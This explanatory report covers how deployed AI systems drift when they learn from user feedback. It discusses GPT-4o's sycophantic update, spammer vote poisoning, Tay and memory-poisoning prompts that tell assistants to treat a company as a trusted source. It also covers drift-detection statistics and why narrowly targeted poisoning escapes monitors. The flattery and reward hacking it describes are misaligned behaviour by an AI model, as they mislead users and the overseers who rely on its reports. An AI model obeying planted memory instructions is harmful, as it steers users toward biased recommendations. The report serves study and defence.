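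The main check that didn't depend on users' approval was hands-on testing by staff. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the fault before release and decided that the numbers mattered more.

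Lambert finds that decision understandable, because researchers learn to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and reports that the people who train chatbots' behaviour aren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a company can favour retention by picking the candidate model that people return to most, even if nobody trained it for that purpose.

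### How long the repair took

Users complained at once and in public. OpenAI's published timeline covers less than a week:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

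The new instructions were a stopgap that OpenAI could apply much faster than a change of model. The rollback may have taken longer for paying customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 30 April that they still had the flattering version, though that information may have been out of date.

The rollback also didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a late-March version known internally as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August, more than three months later. OpenAI had therefore compared HH with a deployed checkpoint that had already drifted.

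A later, less serious case shows how a fault can persist after a fix. The signal was a reward connected with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, not users' ratings. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which apparently didn't worry OpenAI much. The word became more common still with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Some users complained, and the company traced the habit to the Nerdy setting.

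OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data for such words. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. A habit learned from users' ratings could presumably spread in the same way, and restoring an old version of the current model would not remove the habit from a successor already in training.

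### Spammers who vote on their own mail

Email providers have dealt with deliberate false feedback for much longer than chatbot companies have. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Gmail learned from its users. It counted the spam and legitimate messages from each source, using both automatic classification and users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. It calculated a reputation score from these counts and immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam. Because a spam campaign can change by the hour, the filter had to adapt quickly from fairly few examples. Adapting quickly helps against new spam, but it also makes each false click more useful to a spammer.

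Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. Existing detection methods couldn't recognise the attack. A new method, which looked for clusters of accounts, identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

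Google later described similar attacks on Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes from experience of the company's work against abuse that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends three defences:

- limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply;
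- run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and see how much has changed;
- refuse to launch a classifier that fails on a curated set of attacks and normal messages.

The account leaves out whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, how much spam got through and how long any repair took. It is good evidence that attackers try to poison a large commercial system through its feedback buttons, but not that they succeed.

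Gmail's feedback was also incomplete even when no one was trying to manipulate it. As Taylor and colleagues explain, users label only the filter's mistakes, and many hardly ever look in their spam folder, so they report spam in the inbox far more reliably than wanted messages sent to the spam folder. Conversely, if the operator treats unreported messages as legitimate and fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it enter training labeled as legitimate. Google used various rules of thumb when sampling messages to limit such errors.

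### What Tay did and didn't learn

The best-known story of users corrupting a chatbot is much less well documented. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, with a website that promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was soon posting racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft first deleted the worst of them, then suspended the account within 16 hours of Tay's release. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

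Microsoft had tested Tay beforehand. In an apology quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas collection of case studies, the Microsoft executive Peter Lee described extensive filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests under various conditions. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability the company had not foreseen.

It is harder to establish whether Tay learned anything from them. Lee didn't say how the attack worked. PCWorld reports a common belief that people asked Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase doesn't require learning, because the phrase is already in the request. The attack would have changed what Tay did for everyone only if Tay later used the phrase unprompted with other people. Some of Tay's replies may not have come from its conversations.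 Its answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, were so alike that observers suspected someone had written them in advance.

Microsoft intended Tay to improve through conversation, and users got it to say terrible things. But without an account of how they did so, Tay is weak evidence for feedback poisoning and a better example of the risk of releasing a chatbot to people who want to break it. Taking Tay offline left users with no working version, so it was not a repair like the GPT-4o rollback.

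### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Outsiders can influence an assistant through its stored memory, without changing its weights or its ratings. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that had put buttons on their websites offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant followed that instruction, it would treat it as the user's own preference in later, unrelated conversations.

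The company's security researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Several concerned health or finance. All came from real businesses, not criminals. Some of them could use freely available tools that marketers promoted as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

Attempts to plant a memory didn't work equally well on every assistant, and their effect changed over time. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It counted the attempts but did not measure how many succeeded or whether anyone acted on a biased recommendation. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses the firm's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

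A planted note affects only the user whose assistant stored it, while a poisoned update can affect every user. The user can delete the note but may not suspect anything is wrong, because a recommendation for a real company looks ordinary. When an update affects many users, they can compare experiences, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

The threat may grow as agents read more of the web for their users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint on how hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent relies on in unrelated tasks weeks later. This is a threat model, not a report of an attack on real users.

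### How rare harms escape notice

Even simple counts of incidents can be unreliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Its entry on the planted memories, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft had counted 31 companies and about 50 requests. The entry also treats the harm as having already happened, although Microsoft had documented only attempts. Failure rates are also hard to work out, because companies don't publish the number of updates that caused no trouble.

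The people a system harms may also be the least likely to report the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March 2025, before HH was released publicly, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails looked like praise, but they were among the first signs of trouble. The objections to the flattery in April came from OpenAI's most vocal users. In earlier simulations by Williams and colleagues, approval also rose among the users whom the model harmed.

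At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the danger was real, but not how much of it came from any one update or from training on ratings.

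Later figures don't answer that question either. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million if the groups don't overlap, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been unwell without a chatbot. OpenAI would have needed the same measurement from before the spring updates to find out whether they made things worse.

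An overall rate can also hide a problem that is concentrated in a few subjects. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and calls these two subjects exceptions. Someone who used Claude mainly for other things might never have noticed the sycophancy.

Dishonest ratings have changed the answers of small models in the laboratory, but none of these incidents is a confirmed case of such ratings changing what a commercial chatbot tells other people. Perhaps attackers haven't tried, or companies' filters stop them. A successful attack on an obscure subject would also be hard to recognise, because a user who got the false answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

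## Detecting drift, and how much data rare cases need

Public complaints alerted OpenAI to the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A fault that affects one request in 200 is unlikely to cause an outcry, so an operator has to find it in the data. A drift detector compares recent cases with a fixed reference and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Drift in rare cases is hard to detect mainly because there may be too few of them to judge.

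### How many labels a small group needs

Suppose a group supplies 0.5% of a system's traffic, and its error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The operator knows the old rate and wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The test needs labelled cases, which are cases where someone has checked whether the answer was right. For a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the standard formula gives the number as

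$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the chance of detection. Here the result is $(0.794/0.05)^2$, or about 250. The total labelling work depends on whether the operator can recognise the group's requests in advance:

| What the operator labels and watches | Rise to detect | Labels needed |
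|---|---|---|
| Only the group's cases | 5 points | about 250 |
| Random cases, with the group's error rate split out | 5 points | about 50,000 |
| Random cases, with only the overall error rate | 0.025 points | about 8.9 million |

Random sampling takes 200 times as many labels because only one case in 200 comes from the group. The last row assumes that everyone else's error rate stays at 10%, so the overall rate rises only to 10.025%. Halving the group's share would double the second figure and quadruple the third.

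If the service handles 10,000 requests a day, the group makes 50 of them. An operator who labels all 50 needs five days to collect enough data. In that time, a system on Cursor's five-hour cycle could go through 24 versions. An operator who instead labels 100 random requests a day needs about 500 days.

If the operator doesn't know the old error rate precisely, they can compare separate samples from the old and new versions, which takes about 540 of the group's cases for each version. Running both versions on the same inputs takes only about 130 cases if the update introduces errors without fixing any, or about 320 if it introduces errors in 9% of cases and fixes them in 4%. But this comparison detects only drift caused by the update, because a change in the world affects both versions.

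### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. An operator who checks seven groups a day for five days runs 35 tests. If the tests are independent and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{35}$, or about 83%. To bring the overall chance back to 5%, the operator can set the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.05/35, or about 0.14%. The group in the example then needs about 570 labelled cases instead of 250.

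Automated monitoring can produce many more false alarms because it runs so many tests. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model endpoints. Checking each one hourly for four months would take more than half a million tests, and an ordinary 5% test would produce about 27,000 false alarms. They instead reported a change only when their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

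Repeatedly checking a growing dataset makes an error at some point more likely, even though the checks aren't independent. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated outcomes with a fixed rate of 60% and calculated a standard lower bound on that rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong 10% of the time when they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance of at least one error quickly passed 10%. Dividing the error allowance among the checks fixes this, but it requires more data than necessary because it doesn't account for how much the checks overlap.

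### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence instead of testing each batch separately. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the system gets labelled case $t$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The chart follows

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The operator sets $k$ between the acceptable error rate and the unacceptable one. For the group in the example, $k = 0.125$ is halfway. Each error then adds 0.875 and each correct answer subtracts 0.125, but the total never goes below zero. At an error rate of 10% the sum tends to fall by 0.025 per case, and at 15% it tends to rise by the same amount.

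With a threshold of 10, this chart takes about 330 of the group's cases to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about once every 14,000 cases. At 50 cases a day, that is a delay of about a week and a false alarm roughly every nine months. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but give false alarms more often.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tried a more elaborate CUSUM on records from a San Francisco hospital. They used data up to May 2019 to train a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, then left it unchanged and monitored it from December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020, during the pandemic, but didn't raise an alarm until late that year, even though the researchers had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

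They then retrained the model after every ten patients. No alarm followed, and the model stayed well calibrated. In simulations, retraining delayed the median alarm after a large shift by 80 patients. After a small shift, it reduced the share of runs with an alarm to below half, often because the model recovered before there was enough evidence to trigger one. That is a good outcome only if the model also recovers for rare cases. Retraining also leaves less data for monitoring, because a case used in training can't then be a fair test. In the nausea study, 40% of patients were used for retraining and 60% for monitoring.

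### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that an operator can check after every case without inflating the false-alarm rate.

1. Before deployment, the operator measures the system's error rate on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound $U$ on the true rate.
2. After each new labelled case, the operator recalculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment. Unlike an ordinary bound, this one has a high probability of holding at every moment at once.
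3. The test raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rise the operator will tolerate.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the data keep changing or labels arrive late or in batches.

The guarantee makes the test conservative. In one of the researchers' simulations, 1,000 reference cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points. With that margin, a measured error rate of 10% gives $U = 12.5\%$. If the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points, the lower bound has to pass 17.5% to trigger an alarm, so a rise to 15% should never trigger one. Even with no tolerance, the average since deployment responds slowly. After 1,000 cases at 10%, it takes another 1,000 at 15% for the average to reach 12.5%.

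A monitor can respond faster if it starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related scheme that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger. That is a reason to monitor a rare group's own error rate, which rises by 5 points, rather than the overall rate, which rises by 0.025 points.

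The test's main advantage is that harmless changes don't trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a network's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog triggered it.

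### Betting against the hypothesis that nothing has changed

A conformal martingale tests for drift by placing imaginary bets that the data have changed. It gives each case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the truth, and then calculates $p$, roughly the fraction of cases so far that are at least as strange as the newest one. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average.

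The gambler starts with one unit, and each new case multiplies the money by

$$1 + b\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $b$ can be −1, 0 or 1. Choosing $b = -1$ is a bet on strange cases. A case with $p = 0.1$ then multiplies the money by 1.4, and one with $p = 0.9$ multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen cases in a row with $p = 0.1$ would turn one unit into more than 100. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, so the operator can raise an alarm there and look as often as they like.

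In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three public datasets. They changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers and counted the cases before each alarm. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. The last two columns allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

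| Dataset | Betting, lifetime limit | Podkopaev–Ramdas, lifetime limit | Betting, average limit | Podkopaev–Ramdas, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Betting was over three times as fast under the lifetime limit, but most of that advantage disappeared under the average limit, except on the superconductor data. The delays also apply to changes that affected the data as a whole. A run of 116 random cases would average less than one from a group with 0.5% of traffic.

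Standard martingales raise an alarm at any change, including a welcome one. In one of the medical-spending tests, a change in the mix of people made the model's stated ranges more reliable, but the standard version still raised an alarm. Prinster and colleagues' version prevented that alarm by estimating how the mix of inputs had changed and reweighting the old cases to match. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main one raises an alarm and the second does not, the correct answers to the same kinds of question have probably changed.

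### Getting by with fewer labels

All these tests need a label for every case they use. Inputs are much cheaper to collect, so many detectors compare only those. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one number per case, such as the length of a request, and computes

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\rvert,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a value of $x$ or less. With 1,000 cases in each sample, $D$ has to reach about 0.061 for an alarm at the 5% level. If every request from a 0.5% group changed beyond recognition, $D$ would rise by at most 0.005. Each sample would need about 150,000 cases before the threshold fell that low. A large service can collect that many in a day, but a small one can't.

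Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, used this test in an image classifier that keeps learning. The test compares how uncertain a fixed network is about old and new pictures of the same class. When the distribution shifts, the system replaces that class's stored examples. On four benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of relearning from scratch while using far fewer labels, so the detector was good enough to be useful. However, the shifts were artificial, and they changed whole classes rather than a small part of one.

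Comparing inputs can't reveal errors that arise when the questions stay the same but the right answers change, as when a tax rule is amended. To detect these errors, an operator can use a second model as a judge and correct its estimate of the error rate with a few human labels. Suppose the judge flags errors in 8% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it flags errors in 9%, while people find them in 12%. The judge undercounts by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is $8 + (12 - 9) = 11\%$.

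Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. In one experiment, a small language model began at step 200 to receive questions too hard for it, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the test raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding a judge brought the alarm forward to about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest judge, GPT-4.1.

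In an image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the judge and 800 without it. A rival method that used no human labels never raised an alarm. The gain from using the judge is modest, especially since the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

A judge helps more when its verdicts track the human ones more closely. With plenty of unlabelled cases, it reduces the number of labels needed to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. For the 0.5% group, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce 250 labels to about 90, but a correlation of 0.3 would reduce them only to about 230. A judge that handles a dialect poorly would therefore help least with the cases for which labels are hardest to find.

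### Language models behind an interface

An outside auditor has no access to a company's traffic but can write the test questions, which is an advantage for rare cases. The auditor can send 250 questions in an uncommon dialect in a single day, even if real users rarely write in it.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test for detecting changes in a model's behavior. The test sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, and a separate program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier rounds to tell the two sets of scores apart and bets on the next round. The test raises an alarm when the stake has grown twentyfold, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the test's whole run to at most 5%. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small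 differences don't count.

The researchers gradually removed safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed far fewer answers to detect large differences. When the researchers compared Llama 3 with a much better translation model, 100 samples were nearly always enough.

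They also found that training Llama 3 on unrelated tasks had raised its toxicity. The most toxic version was trained on a mixture of tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. But the test can detect a change only if the auditor has thought to score it. A better statistical method would not have made up for OpenAI's lack of a release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

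Other methods check whether a model has changed at all, without scoring its behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues' 14-cent method needs the probabilities behind each answer, and two alternatives they compared it with would cost $146 and $332 a year per model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which a model is close to switching from one answer to another, because a tiny change to the weights can alter those answers sharply. In laboratory tests it was about as accurate as methods with access to probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

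A company could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send them to a better model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It compares the answers with those from a reference copy of the model that the auditor can run, so it mainly suits models with public weights.

These general change detectors work best on a model that is supposed to stay the same. A system that learns from its users every few hours changes by design, so a detector that flagged every update would not show whether anyone was worse off.

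### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some labels arrive too late to help. If the outcome is whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, a system that updates every five hours would go through 144 versions before the first label came in.

Missing labels can do more damage, because they can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose users in a group report 20% of the errors they encounter. At an error rate of 10%, the operator receives error reports on 2% of requests. If the error rate then rises to 15% and discouraged users report only 10% of errors, reports fall to 1.5% of requests.

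Some checks don't require labeled data. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, suggests testing for properties that should stay constant. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A chatbot should give the same medical advice in Welsh as in English. Such tests suit rare groups well, but they miss errors that the system makes consistently. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied them to systems that keep learning.

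Labels are hardest to interpret when the system's own predictions have changed the outcomes they record, as in the earlier pneumonia example. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted, and doctors arrange extra follow-up for 80 of them. Sixteen of those 80 are readmitted, as are 12 of the other 20. The overall rate is 28%, but the model was meant to predict the risk without the extra follow-up, and the rate among patients who didn't receive it is 60%.

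A monitor can recover this figure by giving each flagged patient without follow-up a weight of five, because one in five flagged patients received no follow-up. The correction works only if the hospital's records capture whatever led doctors to follow up some patients and not others. It also fails if doctors follow up every flagged patient, which is more likely when the model is accurate.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that an operator can sometimes do without the weights by monitoring only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk. This requires either complete records of what drove treatment or a selection bias that stays constant over time. The alarm could be delayed considerably if doctors trusted the model too much. When risk rose most among high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly all of them, few affected patients remained untreated and could be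 monitored.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated several strategies for monitoring a readmission model. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when risk changed for all patients but among the slowest in some other settings. The most consistently powerful approach checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident in any of the chosen groups. Randomising treatment sped up detection when outcomes changed for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when outcomes changed for patients without follow-up.

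### Groups nobody has named

A monitor that tracks chosen groups works well only if one of those groups overlaps with the people the system is failing. If affected users make up half of a monitored group, a rise in their error rate from 10% to 15% appears as a rise to 12.5% for the group. Detecting the smaller rise takes about 950 labelled cases instead of 250.

Slice-discovery methods try to find the failing group automatically. A typical method turns each labelled case into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together, then looks for clusters with unusually many errors. Testing many clusters brings back the problem of repeated testing, because a 5% test would flag about 50 of 1,000 clusters even if nothing were wrong with any of them.

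The operator can demand stronger evidence, which raises the number of labelled cases needed per cluster from about 250 to about 860. Alternatively, the operator can search one set of data and test the most suspicious cluster on another, which again takes about 250 fresh cases, provided the operator can recognise new members of the cluster. Either way, the search can find only groups that appear in the labelled data often enough to form a cluster. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about five from the 0.5% group.

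Feng and colleagues' overconfidence check is strict enough in principle to cover every possible group, but in practice they had to choose which groups to average over. An alarm can also go off when nothing has changed, if the model was poorly calibrated for a tiny group from the start.

### Attackers who leave general scores intact

An attacker may want the system to fail only on one subject or after one phrase. If one in 10,000 requests is affected, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to catch such isolated changes. Similarly, a model's general knowledge scores gave little sign that Hillel and colleagues had taught it false claims.

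An operator could test more random prompts, but would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Someone would still have to recognise the false answer as part of a pattern. Tests aimed at likely targets, such as financial news or software libraries, are more efficient, but the operator has to guess the target.

User ratings are a particularly poor check against this attack because false praise also raises the approval score the operator monitors. Answers checked by experts are safer evidence.

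A good set of tests can lose its value with repeated use. Chan warns that a system tested continually may adapt to the tests, especially if the results feed back into training. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would help, but every replacement makes it harder to measure drift against a fixed reference.

### Watching the model's internal features

Some researchers propose looking inside the model for signs of drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares behavioural testing to a driving test for a car that keeps rebuilding its own engine. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check after each update that those features were still there.

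The group gives three reasons why this might work better than testing answers. Checking perhaps 50 known features would be quicker than sampling from an enormous range of prompts. A check that takes little compute could run on every update. The check might also give early warning, since a safety mechanism could weaken internally before the model's answers changed. The group says the tools for this don't exist yet, because current methods describe a fixed model and can't reliably follow a feature as training changes it.

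The nearest existing tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers as it runs and flags, for example, a harmful request. Chan reports that, for monitoring conversations with a fixed model, probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and use a fraction of the compute. Chan lists probes among the methods that nobody has yet applied to continual learning, and expects they won't be sufficient.

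An update could change how the model represents a harmful request without changing how it responds, so a probe trained on the deployed checkpoint might stop working even though the model was still safe. The model could also keep the representation but stop acting on it. To tell these cases apart, an operator would have to retest the model's answers after the update, using new labels.

The case for internal monitoring is even weaker for rare groups. The proposal starts from a behaviour that researchers already know they want to preserve, such as refusing to help with weapons. Nobody has identified the features that let a model answer well in an uncommon dialect, and finding them would require examples from users who already provide too few for testing.

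## Technical limits on how far an update can move a system

An operator can limit how much each update changes the system, instead of waiting to detect drift. The strictest limit is to freeze the weights while the system is in service. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a system safer.

### Should weights change in service at all?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against freezing systems after deployment, calling fixed policies "not a viably safer alternative". They consider systems that can't fully master their surroundings but still receive a reward signal after deployment, such as completed rides or accepted code suggestions. The system's own actions change the situations it encounters next, the world changes independently, people revise what they want, and cases arise that it wasn't trained on. A fixed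 system therefore gets worse until someone retrains it.

One example is an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021, which matches drivers to riders and keeps learning from the outcomes. Each year, it let drivers complete millions of extra rides and brought in over $30 million in additional revenue. Before the global launch, Lyft ran experiments that switched live traffic back and forth between algorithms.

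Behdin and colleagues concede that their argument applies only where the reward signal can be trusted. A completed ride is fairly strong evidence that a match worked. They also count acceptance rates for suggestions as reliable, but Cursor's two cases of reward hacking make that harder to accept. They answer the objection that regular retraining already keeps systems current by saying that it restricts updates to the times and directions people think of, but that restriction is a large part of why retraining appeals to people worried about safety.

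The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative starts from the problem that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request and the user objects that they need the answer for legitimate security work. Many such users are honest. An assistant that learns from their satisfaction will learn to give way when people object, even though nobody has attacked it, and its original refusal test will no longer reflect how it behaves. This scenario is hypothetical, but experiments by Ung and colleagues showed that later training can erase safety skills.

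Both arguments can be right, because a system goes out of date if it is frozen, but its tests go out of date if it keeps learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and inscrutable than when they are bounded and legible. An update is bounded if it can't carry the system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. It is legible if people can read what the system learned, for example because it is stored as text. A filter can then check what the system has kept.

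Storing knowledge as text has drawbacks too. An agent can copy its notes to other agents far more easily than its weights. Readable notes help only if somebody reads them, and the recommendations that companies tried to plant in assistants' memories were in plain language. The essay also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system inventing whole new fields of knowledge could not keep them all in its context and would have to change its weights. If systems that change their weights proved much more capable, competition could push companies to release them.

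Nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way they can read a note, so limits on weight updates have to be numerical.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which may be the deployed checkpoint. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

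Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give the probabilities of each answer under the new model and the reference. KL is the divergence between the two, as in the experiments on forgetting, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. If the model can fit every request separately, the best solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

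The penalty therefore doesn't cap the change, because a large enough difference in reward will outweigh it. Suppose that on one rare kind of request, the reward is mistakenly 0.5 higher for a wrong answer than for the right one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the wrong answer then rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the new model gives it 89% of the time.

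The divergence on those requests is about 2.3. If they make up 0.5% of traffic and nothing else changes, the average divergence is 0.012. The average would be the same if the model had raised the probability of an answer from 5% to just under 9% on every request. An operator who watches the average can't tell a slight change everywhere from a collapse on one request in 200. A hard cap on the average has the same weakness, because large changes on rare requests raise the average only slightly.

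The penalty gives better protection against entirely new behaviour. With the same numbers, an answer that the reference model gave once in a million times would appear only about once in 6,800, and an answer it never gave would never appear. This fits Hillel and colleagues' finding that dishonest ratings taught a model to write insecure code, which it could already do, more easily than they taught it false facts.

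The inputs on which the operator measures distance also matter. Luo and colleagues showed that a small divergence on new training inputs guarantees little about divergence on old ones. Distance is only a rough guide to harm, since a harmless change of tone can alter many words, while an error in a dose may alter only one. A model held close to a faulty reference tends to keep the reference's faults. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it returned to a version that was already too sycophantic.

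A cap that applies to each input separately avoids the problem with averages. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, blend a new policy $\pi$ with the initial one, $\pi_0$:

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s).$$

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. With $\alpha=0.1$, an action that had a 5% probability must stay between 4.5% and 14.5%, however rare the situation. Thomas and colleagues used the blend to stop the new policy from fitting quirks in a small dataset, but it also strictly limits change.

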